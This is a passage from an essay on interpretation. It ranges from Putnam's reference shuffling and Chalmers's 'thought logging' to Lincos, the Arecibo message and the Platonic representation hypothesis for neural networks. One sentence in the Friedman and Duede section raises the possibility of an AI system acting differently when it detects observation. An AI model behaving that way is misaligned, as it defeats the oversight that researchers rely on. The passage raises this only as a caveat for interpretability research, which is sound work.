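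Nagel's reply seems right about what could exist. Davidson has a better case about what we could recognise, since it is hard to say what would convince us that a completely uninterpretable pattern was thought. But machines are rarely completely uninterpretable. A network that predicts protein structures gives answers that biologists can understand and check. We may not have translated the computation between the input and the answer, but the successful predictions are good evidence that it captures something true about proteins. Even Davidson found this kind of local failure of translation intelligible, and it may be the kind that matters in practice.

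### Shuffling what words refer to

Suppose translation succeeds and we know exactly which of a speaker's sentences are true. Hilary Putnam showed that this still doesn't determine what the words refer to. His argument works for a language of any size, but an example with three objects is enough to illustrate it.

A hypothetical world contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom and a mat. Rex barks and chases Tom, and Tom is on the mat. We could then replace the dog with the cat, the cat with the mat and the mat with the dog throughout the dictionary.

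| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tom" | the cat | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | the dog |
| "barks" | true of the dog | true of the cat |
| "chases" | relates the dog to the cat | relates the cat to the mat |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat | relates the mat to the dog |

On the shuffled reading, "Rex barks" means that the cat belongs to the group containing only the cat, which is true. "Tom barks" means that the mat belongs to that group, which is still false. "Tom is on the mat" is now about the mat and the dog, and it is still true because the meaning of "is on" has changed to match.

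The same thing happens with every sentence. Call the shuffle π, so that a name that used to refer to an object *a* now refers to π(*a*). If *P* is the set of things to which a predicate used to apply, the new set *P*′ follows the rule

$$\pi(a) \in P' \iff a \in P.$$

The change in the names and the change in the predicates cancel out, so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built from them with "not" or "and" do too, since a longer sentence's truth depends only on the truth of its parts. "Something barks" and "everything barks" also keep their truth values, because the shuffle only rearranges the same three objects. Putnam's own version preserves the truth value of each sentence in every possible situation, not just the actual one.

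The obvious objection is that "Rex" refers to the dog because the dog, and not the cat, causes people to use the name. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory. The words in "Rex causes people to say 'Rex'" can be reinterpreted like any others, and a suitable reinterpretation of "causes" will keep the sentence true. Many philosophers answer that causation itself connects the name to the dog, whatever anyone says about causation. That seems a fair answer, but it means something besides the truth of our sentences has to fix what they are about.

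David Lewis proposed that this something is the naturalness of properties. He argued that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things that have them really are alike. In a town, for example, the animals that really bark have similar throats and a common ancestry, whereas a shuffled "barks" might be true of some cats, a doormat and a lamppost, which have nothing in common except that the shuffle assigns the word to them. Lewis held that natural properties are more eligible to be the meanings of words. On his view, the best interpretation is the one that does best overall at fitting how people use their words and giving those words eligible meanings. The shuffled reading makes all the same sentences true, but it loses because the meanings it assigns are less eligible.

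This is a substantive assumption about the world, and no list of true sentences can establish it, because the list is equally true on the shuffled reading. Lewis has to assume that the world itself makes some groupings better than others, whoever is describing it, and that this helps determine what words mean. The first assumption is close to the hopeful idea that the world favours certain concepts, which natural latents are an attempt to make mathematically precise for one class of cases. So explaining how an outsider could identify concepts requires that hopeful idea again.

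Even if Lewis is right, naturalness settles some cases much better than others. It easily excludes the group with the doormat and the lamppost. It is less obvious that rabbits are more natural than rabbit stages, and "marriage" is probably not very natural. Giving naturalness too much weight can even mislead someone interpreting a network. "Fish" is a much more natural meaning than "fish or the fingers of someone holding a fish", but the second better describes what some image models detect.

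### What access to the internals adds

Lewis also gave the interpreter more evidence than Davidson did. In 1974 he imagined an interpreter who starts from a complete description of a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out Karl's beliefs and desires and what his words mean. Nobody has such a description of a person, but researchers nearly have one for an AI system, so Chalmers proposes a computational version of the problem. The interpreter starts with the system's algorithm, its internal states and the relevant facts about its environment, and has to work out the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain.

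Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's most important propositional attitudes. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. An interpreter can use two kinds of principle to derive such entries from activations. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those in which the system learned. According to use principles, a state represents whatever the behaviour it drives is directed at. Chalmers notes that information principles work well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, while use principles often leave the meaning indeterminate.

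Suppose that researchers studying the chess log find an internal state that is high in positions from which the program usually goes on to win, and that the program always picks the move that raises it most. One interpretation is that the state means "I am winning" and the program wants to win. Another is that the state means "I am losing" and the program wants to lose, but is nearly always wrong about how it is doing. Both interpretations fit every move and every activation. We reject the second by the principle of charity, because it makes the program absurdly mistaken. An information principle would also reject it, but only because it assumes that states are mostly accurate under the right conditions. An interpreter therefore needs an assumption of this kind even with full access to the internals.

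*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, bases a general objection to thought logging on this. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to log, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The paper concludes that we must either find stricter constraints or give up the idea that an agent's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it.

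This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the log to record the one true set of beliefs, but a much smaller one for someone who wants to predict what the machine will do. Rabbits and rabbit stages never lead to different predictions, so a safety researcher can ignore the difference. The dangerous interpretations are those that agree on every test so far but lead to different predictions later, and further evidence can distinguish between them.

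In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss several rivals of this kind. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" is true. A successful probe might have found the model's representation of truth, or of what experts widely believe, since the two mostly coincide. An early probe worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones, so it had not found anything as general as truth. Later researchers found a direction that generalised better and a second that was sensitive to negation. Probes of the Othello network also give very different results depending on whether researchers label the tiles by colour or relative to the player whose turn it is.

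Even a perfect truth probe might not show what a model believes. Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as settled for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court but refuse to bet on it at home. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false statements can't tell belief from acceptance. To do that, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and watch what the model does.

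Their case about intention is more awkward, because researchers had already looked inside the model. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on "hat" as the final word while "cat" still influences the line. Williams, a philosopher, took this as evidence that the model isn't committed to "hat" the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a backup plan and shape their main plan around it. The two sides accept the same facts about the mechanism but disagree about which human concept it resembles.

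Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretation should begin with behaviour across many contexts, much as a biologist needs to know that birds fly to make sense of a feather. In one study they describe, language models gave their opinion on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Their opinions and choices both shifted after the models debated the subject or read about it. This is useful to know whether or not the models have beliefs. But Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a system that detects observation may act differently. Quine's linguist could at least assume that the speaker wasn't performing for him. If we can't assume this of a machine, we have good reason to check its internals as well.

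Meaning may depend partly on facts outside both the machine and its behaviour. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition from water. Someone there who says "water" means that other liquid, even if they can't tell it from water and are in every relevant respect like someone on Earth. The example supports externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) use the externalist tradition to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts, including ones people already rely on AI to track, such as cancer and creditworthiness. On this kind of view, a network's output could be about cancer because of how the network came to be connected with cancer patients and their doctors, even if none of its internal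 states resembles a doctor's understanding of the disease.

If that is right, an interpreter who examines only the weights will miss part of what the states mean, but one who also knows the training data and how people use the system will have much of the history. But sharing a concept with a machine in this sense may do little to help us predict its behavior. A network could refer to cancer and still detect it by the ruler that doctors tend to place beside a suspicious mole. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes interpreters can use narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. The narrow content of "water" would be something like "the clear liquid around here".

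According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever argue in another work that findings about mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. They imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits, so studying firing neurons would not reveal it. This seems less of a problem for an artificial network, because researchers can record its entire computation. However, a constraint could still be spread too thinly for current tools to find.

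Access to a model's internals clearly does let an interpreter intervene, which no field linguist can do. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as it should if it had acquired a new belief. But when it had to complete a sentence beginning "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both. The edit had changed something that functioned like a belief in some ways but not others, and Davidson's interpreter, who has to attribute a coherent set of beliefs to the model, would struggle to say what it was. Chalmers expects that we may need to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories designed for machines.

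## What have messages designed for extraterrestrials shown?

Someone who writes to extraterrestrials can't repeat a word and wait for a nod, as Quine's linguist could, because a reply might take thousands of years. The writer has to include instructions for reading the message in the message itself, using only what both sides already have in common, which may be little more than the physical universe. No extraterrestrial has answered yet, so the evidence comes from how people designed these messages and from trials in which other people tried to read them. This is still about as close as anyone has come to testing how much an interpreter can understand from a shared world alone.

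### A language that teaches itself

The most thorough attempt is Lincos, which Freudenthal published in 1960. Its words are radio signals of different lengths and wavelengths, and its punctuation marks are pauses. In *Towards a Cosmic Language*, Freudenthal (1980) expects the receiver to understand without explanation that a longer pause marks a bigger break.

Lincos, a language designed for radio messages to extraterrestrials, starts with arithmetic. One reason is that mathematics is universal. *Communication Against Logical Form* (Latronico, 2008) gives a more practical one. By radio, a sender can show a number or a length of time, but not a stone or a rabbit. Four pulses, for example, are four of something. Everything else in Lincos has to be built from numbers and durations.

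Freudenthal first demonstrates how not to do it. Suppose the broadcast begins with four pulses, the unknown word POF, two pulses, the unknown word RIK and six pulses. Then come two pulses, POF, one pulse, RIK and three pulses. The natural reading is 4 + 2 = 6 and 2 + 1 = 3. But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", so that 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. More examples of this kind wouldn't help, because *a* + *b* = *c* is true exactly when *a* = *c* − *b*. Freudenthal's solution is to introduce one unknown word at a time. A short version of the lesson, with ordinary symbols in place of the Lincos words once the receiver has learned them, might go like this:

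| Broadcast | What the receiver should learn |
|---|---|
| ●●●● RIK ●●●● | RIK means "equals" |
| ●●●● POF ●● = ●●●●●● | POF means "plus" |
| ● = 1, ●● = 10, ●●● = 11, ●●●● = 100 | how to write numbers in binary |
| 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, then 3 + A = A + 3 | A stands for any number |

The broadcast next introduces logic, teaching "implies" by placing the new word between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, such as *x* + 2 = 7 and *x* = 5. It uses repeating fractions to introduce "and so on", which Freudenthal regards as the key to all mathematics.

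The broadcast then introduces time. The receiver hears the unknown word DUR, a long dash, "equals", another unknown word SEC, and a number. After several dashes of different lengths, the receiver should notice that the number is always proportional to the length of the dash, and conclude that DUR means duration and SEC is a unit of time. From then on a clock ticks in the background, so later lessons can refer to events by date.

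Human behaviour is harder to convey, and Freudenthal does it through scenes of dialogue. The characters have no bodies yet and the language has no words for movement, so all they can do is talk about maths. Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* reproduces a scene in which Ha asks Hb for the *x* such that 4*x* = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha responds with a new word, "Mal". Hb tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again. When Hb answers 5/2, Ha says "Ben". After many such scenes, the receiver should work out that Ha and Hb are speakers, and that "Ben" and "Mal" express approval and disapproval. Other scenes introduce knowing, wanting, promising and playing games.

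The broadcast introduces space last. The distance between two characters is proportional to how long a message takes to get from one to the other. The broadcast then gives the speed of light and a formula for the wavelengths that hydrogen emits, from which the receiver can calculate our unit of length. The receiver can work out our unit of mass in the same way from the law of gravitation. Here the receiver learns a lot from the shared world, because hydrogen emits the same wavelengths everywhere.

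### Where human habits come in

Ha says the first "Mal" because Hb hasn't reduced 10/4 to its lowest terms, even though the answer is correct. Freudenthal includes this to separate "bad" from "false", but it relies on a receiver who can imagine why anyone would object to a true answer. Any schoolchild could explain the objection, but a being that had never had a maths teacher might look for another feature that 10/4 and 1/4 share and 5/2 lacks, such as a denominator of 4. More scenes would rule that out, but the receiver would still have to think of the right explanation.

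The later vocabulary depends even more on how people live. It includes "polite" and "obliged", and the characters form alliances and pay forfeits. Bassi notes that Freudenthal deliberately kept some ambiguities of human languages, such as the several senses of "why", on the grounds that they may have "deep roots in human behavior". A new character, Ba, can observe events and make noises but can't speak or count. The broadcast then classes Ba as "animal" and the others as "human". Shortly before this, Freudenthal suggests sending a chart of the ages at which humans learn to speak and count, so a careful receiver might well take Ba for a baby.

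Even the first line of the lesson, "Four RIK four", is ambiguous. It would also be true if RIK meant "is at least as big as", and so would every other equation in the broadcast. A receiver who notices that "five RIK three" never appears will probably settle on "equals", but only by assuming that the sender would have included such an example if it were true. Latronico similarly points out that if the examples of "equals" use only the numbers from 1 to 5, they don't formally settle what the word means next to a 6. The receiver has to assume that a speaker produced the signal in order to communicate and ask what that speaker probably meant, which is close to the principle of charity.

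Freudenthal openly assumes from the start that the receivers are mentally akin to humans, whatever their bodies are like. Bassi explains that such receivers would need an intuitive grasp of arithmetic and a language of their own that handles context, presupposition and implication in essentially the way ours do. Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, thinks that messages built from mathematics and logic are of limited use unless their designers also consider how the receivers think. On his account, communication needs intersubjectivity, the sharing of experiences about objects and events. Humans and aliens might attend to the same thing, but would have more trouble understanding each other's emotions and intentions, because that takes more knowledge of the other's history.

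So Lincos starts with concepts that can be learned from the world and moves steadily towards ones that can't. The order is much the same as in the arguments about natural concepts, where number was a strong candidate and marriage a weak one. How far an alien would get is unknown. According to Latronico, nobody has transmitted the Lincos programme, and Freudenthal never published the planned second volume.

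### Messages as pictures

The astronomer Frank Drake designed a message that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted in November 1974 towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The message was sent during a ceremony for the refurbished telescope and was more a demonstration than a serious attempt at contact.

The Arecibo message contained 1,679 bits. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so a receiver who suspects that the bits form a rectangle has only two shapes to try. The bits look like noise in 23 rows of 73, but in 73 rows of 23 they form a crude picture that includes the numbers from one to ten, the atomic numbers of five chemical elements, a double helix, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope that sent the message.

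The number of bits in the Arecibo message, 1,679, has the same factors for anyone who can multiply, and a hydrogen atom has one proton on every planet. But nothing in the message indicates that 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15 are atomic numbers, and a receiver also has to think of arranging the bits in a grid and treating the result as a shape. This comes naturally to people who see well and grew up with drawings. Other receivers might find no obvious purpose in the few dozen bits that make up the human figure.

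The art historian Ernst Gombrich raised this problem in 1972 about a plaque that NASA attached to the Pioneer 10 spacecraft. The plaque shows a naked man and woman, a map for locating the Sun, and the spacecraft's route out of the solar system, with an arrow for its direction. Gombrich pointed out that an arrow is a conventional symbol, and that a species that had never had anything like bows and arrows would have no reason to read it as a direction. The man raises a hand in greeting, a gesture that not everyone on Earth would recognise. Gombrich argued more generally that people can read a picture only if they already know what sorts of thing it might show.

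That criticism seems right about the arrow and the hand, but it is less damaging to the map. The map identifies the Sun by its position relative to several pulsars, stars that emit radio pulses at very regular intervals. An astronomer anywhere in the galaxy could in principle check a guess about the map against the sky, but astronomy would not confirm a guess about the hand.

### What happened when people tried to read them

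To understand a message, a receiver has to detect it, decode it and interpret it. Detecting it means noticing that a signal is artificial and extracting it from the noise. Decoding it means finding the format in which the signal becomes a number, a picture or a sentence, and interpreting it means working out what the sender meant. Trials with human receivers have had quite different results at each stage.

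Drake ran an early trial on the people who had attended a 1961 meeting about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He gave them a string of 551 bits, told them it was a hypothetical message from space, and asked what it meant. The bits formed a grid of 19 by 29, and Scientific American describes the picture as including a human, our solar system, and oxygen and carbon atoms. Only the engineer Bernard Oliver decoded it, and he replied with a coded picture of a martini glass with an olive. According to BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, many of Drake's images took a good deal of imagination to interpret.

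This is a poor result, even if some of the others were just busy. Drake had picked the nine people who had thought hardest about this problem, and they were humans living at the same time as him, with mostly the same education.

Larger groups do better. In 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller posted a message of about two million bits on social media. It encoded a frame to explain the format, two pages of mathematics and four images. To claim a solution, people had to answer six questions about the contents. Heller reported in 2017 that he had received over 300 replies within a month, 66 of them with correct solutions. About half of the solvers had worked independently, and the rest had help from online discussions and spoilers.

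The most realistic trial so far is *A Sign in Space*, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message to three radio observatories on Earth, and the public had to extract and decode it. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio data in ten days. Decoding it took over a year. The SETI Institute (2024) reported that in June 2024 de Paulis received a solution from a father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, who had found a picture of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

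The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* explains that the picture consisted of blocks with 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The image moved, and the amino acids appeared for only about a tenth of a second. The designers confirmed that they had meant to depict amino acids, but KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that the community could not agree on what the amino acids represented. De Paulis, quoted by ESA, said that the Chaffins had found the ingredients of the recipe but that people still had to interpret it.

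De Paulis meant the work to be open-ended and there may be no single right answer, so the lack of an agreed interpretation is not simply a failure. But it does show that people can decode much of a message without agreeing on what it is for. Interpretability researchers can be in the same position if they know that a state in a network responds to Texas but not what the network uses it for.

The successes also need careful interpretation. Ken Chaffin described the decoded image as using a "universal (hopefully)" notation for molecules, but human chemists invented that notation, and anyone who took chemistry at school has probably seen it. All the receivers in these trials had human eyes and had seen thousands of diagrams, and no one can run the trial on anybody else. A success therefore shows that the message contains enough information for a reader with a human background, but not how much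 of that background the reader needed. Failures are more informative. If Drake's colleagues couldn't decode his picture, sharing a physical world with him was not enough, even though they had nearly everything else in common with him too.

### Would aliens share our science?

All these messages assume that the receivers know some of the same science as we do. The astronomer Carl Sagan defended the assumption by saying that we share with aliens "the universe around us, science and mathematics". Philosophers call this the "one world, one science" argument. The argument is that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, so any two scientific civilisations will have discovered some of the same things and can begin by talking about those.

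The philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejects the middle step. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he describes science as an interaction between nature and its investigators, so its content depends on their bodies, senses and societies as well as on nature. Alien science could differ from ours in how it formulates results, which topics it pursues and which concepts it uses. For instance, a species living in a dark ocean under a mile of ice might have a superb theory of currents and no astronomy. Rescher concludes that we should presume the science of remote aliens to be beyond our intellectual reach, as the science of our own distant future is.

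Rescher's last step requires concepts so different from ours that we couldn't learn them, and the dependence of science on its investigators doesn't establish that alien concepts would differ that much. Different topics would make a conversation harder to start, but not impossible. The ocean species would have different topics from us, but we also have a theory of currents and could probably learn from theirs.

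Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, worries that aliens might not have our mathematics either. People took thousands of years to invent a symbol for zero and a notation in which a digit's place determines its value. Non-Euclidean geometries appeared about two thousand years after Euclid. Those who think mathematical discoveries are inevitable note that Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Swartz replies that nobody else was inventing Newton's mechanics at the time. This history matters for Lincos because the third line of the lesson above requires the receiver to understand place-value notation. However, understanding an idea from examples is much easier than inventing it, as children regularly show.

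The philosopher André Kukla's objection is more surprising, because he grants Sagan nearly everything, including that aliens might divide up the world as we do, and argues that the inference still fails. A blog post on the paper, *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), sets out the reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Humans and aliens live under the same laws of nature, and may even have similar concepts.
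2. Each civilisation knows only some of the truths of science and mathematics.
3. The truths that aliens know might therefore not overlap with ours at all. Call this possibility X.
4. X is incompatible with shared science, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Anyone who is confident of shared science has to consider X unlikely.
5. We have no good reason to consider X likely or unlikely.
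6. So we have no right to be confident of shared science.

Kukla calls this the selection problem, and a hypothetical example shows why it is worth taking seriously. If there were a million scientific truths and two civilisations each knew a thousand of them, picked at random, they would share one on average, with a 37% chance of sharing none. If there were a billion truths, they would almost certainly share none.

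Nobody picks truths at random, though. One reply is that both sides will have found the fundamental laws. Kukla answers that there may be no such laws, or a huge number of them, and that we have no reason to think either side has got that far. Another reply is that aliens who send radio messages must know the physics of radio. Kukla answers that an organism could evolve to emit and detect radio waves without knowing any physics, and that aliens might not use radio. More generally, we know only that the aliens are intelligent, and humans were intelligent long before they had any science.

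The inequality in step 4 is correct but adds little. X is practically the denial of shared science, so being undecided about one already means being undecided about the other, and the argument depends entirely on step 5. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* objects that Sagan was talking only about civilisations that can send messages between the stars. That ability is evidence about what they know. Modern physics also covers objects of every size, so whatever aliens study, we have probably studied something on the same scale. Minsky's sparseness principle also helps the case for shared science, because it implies that simple ideas turn up first.

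Kukla's defenders might reply that aliens could have technology without science. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* points out that human civilisation was technological for thousands of years before modern science existed, and Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, considers whether aliens could build their machines without any theory of how they work. People did brew beer and smelt iron that way, but nobody built a radio until physicists had predicted radio waves from a theory and then produced them in a laboratory. One species is a small sample, but it's a reason to expect some overlap with anyone who can contact us. Kukla does show that sharing one world isn't enough, and that the argument also needs a premise about what the other side has been doing in that world.

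Kukla also thinks the argument is unnecessary, because babies learn to talk without sharing any topics of conversation with adults. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* replies that babies share a great deal with adults, including a human body, a home and perhaps an innate capacity for language. Babies can also try out a word and see what happens, which nobody can do with a message from M13.

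### An alien program on your own computer

The communications engineer Brian McConnell points out that asking a question and getting an answer would take about eight years even for the nearest star. He suggests that a sensible alien would therefore send programs, which the receivers could run on their own computers and question as often as they liked. A few dozen equations could teach the symbols for arithmetic, comparison and branching, which are enough to define a programming language. Paul Fitzpatrick, formerly of MIT, has worked out a complete language of this kind from four symbols. McConnell warns that receivers might be able to run a program without understanding how it works or what it is for, as already happens with machine-learning systems on Earth.

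A neural network is a lot like one of these programs, but it lacks the sender behind every interstellar message, who wants readers to understand it. Freudenthal contrasted Lincos with military codes, whose designers try to make them unreadable. The inside of a network was designed neither to be understood nor to be unreadable. Nobody chose a prime number of activations as a hint or put the easy lessons first, so researchers can't ask what a helpful sender would have meant.

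Researchers studying a network do have control over which examples they test. Someone reading Lincos has only the examples that Freudenthal selected, and can't find out whether RIK means "equals" or "is at least as big as" if he never included a case that distinguishes them. A researcher who finds a state in a network that is active for "four RIK four" can enter "five RIK three" and see whether the state is active again. If the answer is unclear, the researcher can quickly try many more pairs of numbers. Unlike an astronomer receiving a signal, the researcher can also intervene in the system, as in the Othello experiment.

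Researchers also control how a network is made, so they can train a second one from scratch, with a different design or different data, and compare it with the first. Nobody can rerun the history of another planet to see whether its inhabitants would discover the same physics again.

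## Do separately trained neural networks come to represent the world alike?

Researchers have compared separately trained networks since the mid-2010s. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that different networks often represented the same things in similar, though far from identical, ways. A few studies also found more similarity among stronger networks. One, from 2021, called this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. On this view, all successful networks resemble each other, while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way.

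In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even if some learn only from pictures and others only from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, the shadows are a network's training data, so a photograph of a dog and a sentence about the dog are two shadows of the same animal.

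The most interesting comparison is between vision models and language models. Two networks trained on the same photographs might develop similar representations just by picking up the same quirks of those photographs. A vision model and a language model share no such quirks, so if their representations become similar, the more likely cause is the world that both the pictures and the text describe.

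### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that modern networks have to perform many tasks. Many different representations would work for a network that only tells cats from dogs, because it needs little else from a picture. Far fewer would work if it also had to judge distances, read signs and recognise the weather. Each extra task rules some out, and predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to a very large number of tasks.

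Another reason is capacity. If there is a best representation, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it. Small networks that can't express it may learn different, worse ones.

Large networks also pose a problem, because they could fit the same data in countless contrived ways. Huh and colleagues point out that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and suggest that this tendency grows with size. Minsky's sparseness argument relied on much the same preference for simplicity, though he expected it of any mind that tries simple ideas first.

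The capacity argument holds only if different networks have the same best representation. Harwood's two players had different goals, and their best representations differed. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and apply their argument only to systems that do many tasks well. They say that a network that only predicts protein structures may use shortcuts that no other system would share.

The simplicity argument has some theoretical support. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, most of the best solutions to the training problem are not shared between networks, and networks reach a shared one entirely because of a bias in stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network in small, partly random steps. If real networks behave like this model, two of them might agree partly because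 they learned in the same way, not only because they face the same world, and a mind that learned differently might not share their representations.

### A world in which convergence is guaranteed

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into exactly one picture, a writer turns it into exactly one sentence, and you could recover the event from either.

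A network learns from the pictures through contrastive learning, which trains it to predict whether two pictures come from events close together in time or from two random moments. The network gives each picture a vector and bases its prediction on the dot product of the two vectors, which is larger when they are long and point in similar directions.

To play perfectly, the network needs to know how much more often two pictures occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

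$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Suppose a picture of snow and a picture of a sledge each make up 1% of all observations. If two observations were drawn at random, they would be snow and then a sledge 0.01% of the time. If two observations from nearby moments are snow and then a sledge 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 50 and the PMI is about 3.9. For two unrelated things, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0.

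A network that plays perfectly ends up with vectors *f* that satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c,$$

where *c* is the same for every pair. (Such vectors exist only if the world is smooth enough, a condition that Huh and colleagues call somewhat strict.)

Now let a second network play the same game with sentences. Each event has one picture and one sentence, so two sentences occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures do. The table of PMI values is therefore the same, and the two networks' dot products can differ only by a constant. The constant disappears when we work out the squared distance between two vectors,

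$$f(a)\cdot f(a)+f(b)\cdot f(b)-2\,f(a)\cdot f(b).$$

The distance between any two events is therefore exactly the same in both networks, although one was trained only on pictures and the other only on sentences. The individual vectors can still differ, because rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change the distances between them.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption of perfect, one-to-one views, which text and photographs don't satisfy. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues borrow from a reviewer. The assumption plays much the same role as Wentworth and Lorell's requirement that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof holds strictly only for lossless views. As a starting point for a more realistic version, they suggest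 that networks will agree only as far as their capacity and the information common to their inputs allow.

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, examines a later theorem about JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view from another. This theorem also assumes that every view determines the state of the world, so it has the same problem with captions. Li adds that if the two views in each training pair always show the same state, then in all but trivial cases the training goal does not determine the representation. Two networks can both reach the goal perfectly and still differ as much as the measure allows. In Huh and colleagues' game, by contrast, the network learns which *different* events tend to occur together, and this determines the distances.

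Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs and used the PMI values to arrange the colours in a space. They then arranged 20 colour words by the distances between them in two language models, and got roughly the same layout. But colours are an unusually favourable case, since they vary in only a few ways and people write about them often.

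### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on whole networks, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Take *n* items, such as pictures with captions. For each item *i*, find the *k* items that network A places closest to it, *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*), and do the same for network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

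It runs from 0, when the lists never overlap, to 1, when they are always the same.

As a toy example, suppose two models represent each of five animals with a vector containing one number. A vision model places the dog at 1, the wolf at 2, the cat at 4, the shark at 9 and the jellyfish at 12. A language model trained on a lot of text about pets and dangerous animals places the cat at 1, the dog at 2, the wolf at 6, the shark at 8 and the jellyfish at 13. With *k* = 2, the lists are as follows.

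| Animal | Vision model's two nearest | Language model's two nearest | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | dog, cat | shark, dog | 1 |
| cat | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| shark | jellyfish, cat | wolf, jellyfish | 1 |
| jellyfish | shark, cat | shark, wolf | 1 |

The two models share 7 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.7. Chance alone would give 0.5 on average, because each animal has only four possible neighbours and each list contains two of them. With *k* = 1, the same two models score 0.2, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance, because their nearest neighbours match only for the shark, which is closest to the jellyfish in both.

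### The evidence in 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other, using 1,000 photographs of places and *k* = 10. They also tested how well each model could be adapted to 19 other visual tasks. Models that did well on more of these tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied a good deal. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of the same design trained on different collections of images, many of them artificial. Some of the variation among weak models may just reflect their unusual training images.

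To compare vision and language, the researchers gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, again with *k* = 10, and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

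Even so, the scores reached only about 0.16, meaning that the best-matched models agreed, on average, on 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give just under 0.01, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a sign of major differences. Missing information probably explains part of it, since scores rose when they replaced short captions with more detailed ones in another collection.

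The result also depended on how the researchers measured similarity and how they represented each caption. They first used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all items instead of just the closest ones, and found only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same kind. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours on the grounds that the exact similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also averaged each language model's activations over the whole caption, because the activations for the last word alone gave no strong signal. Both choices are reasonable, but the researchers made them knowing which options showed convergence, so independent tests were especially useful.

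### Large networks can look alike by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which a network's size can raise its similarity scores with another network, even if the two have nothing in common.

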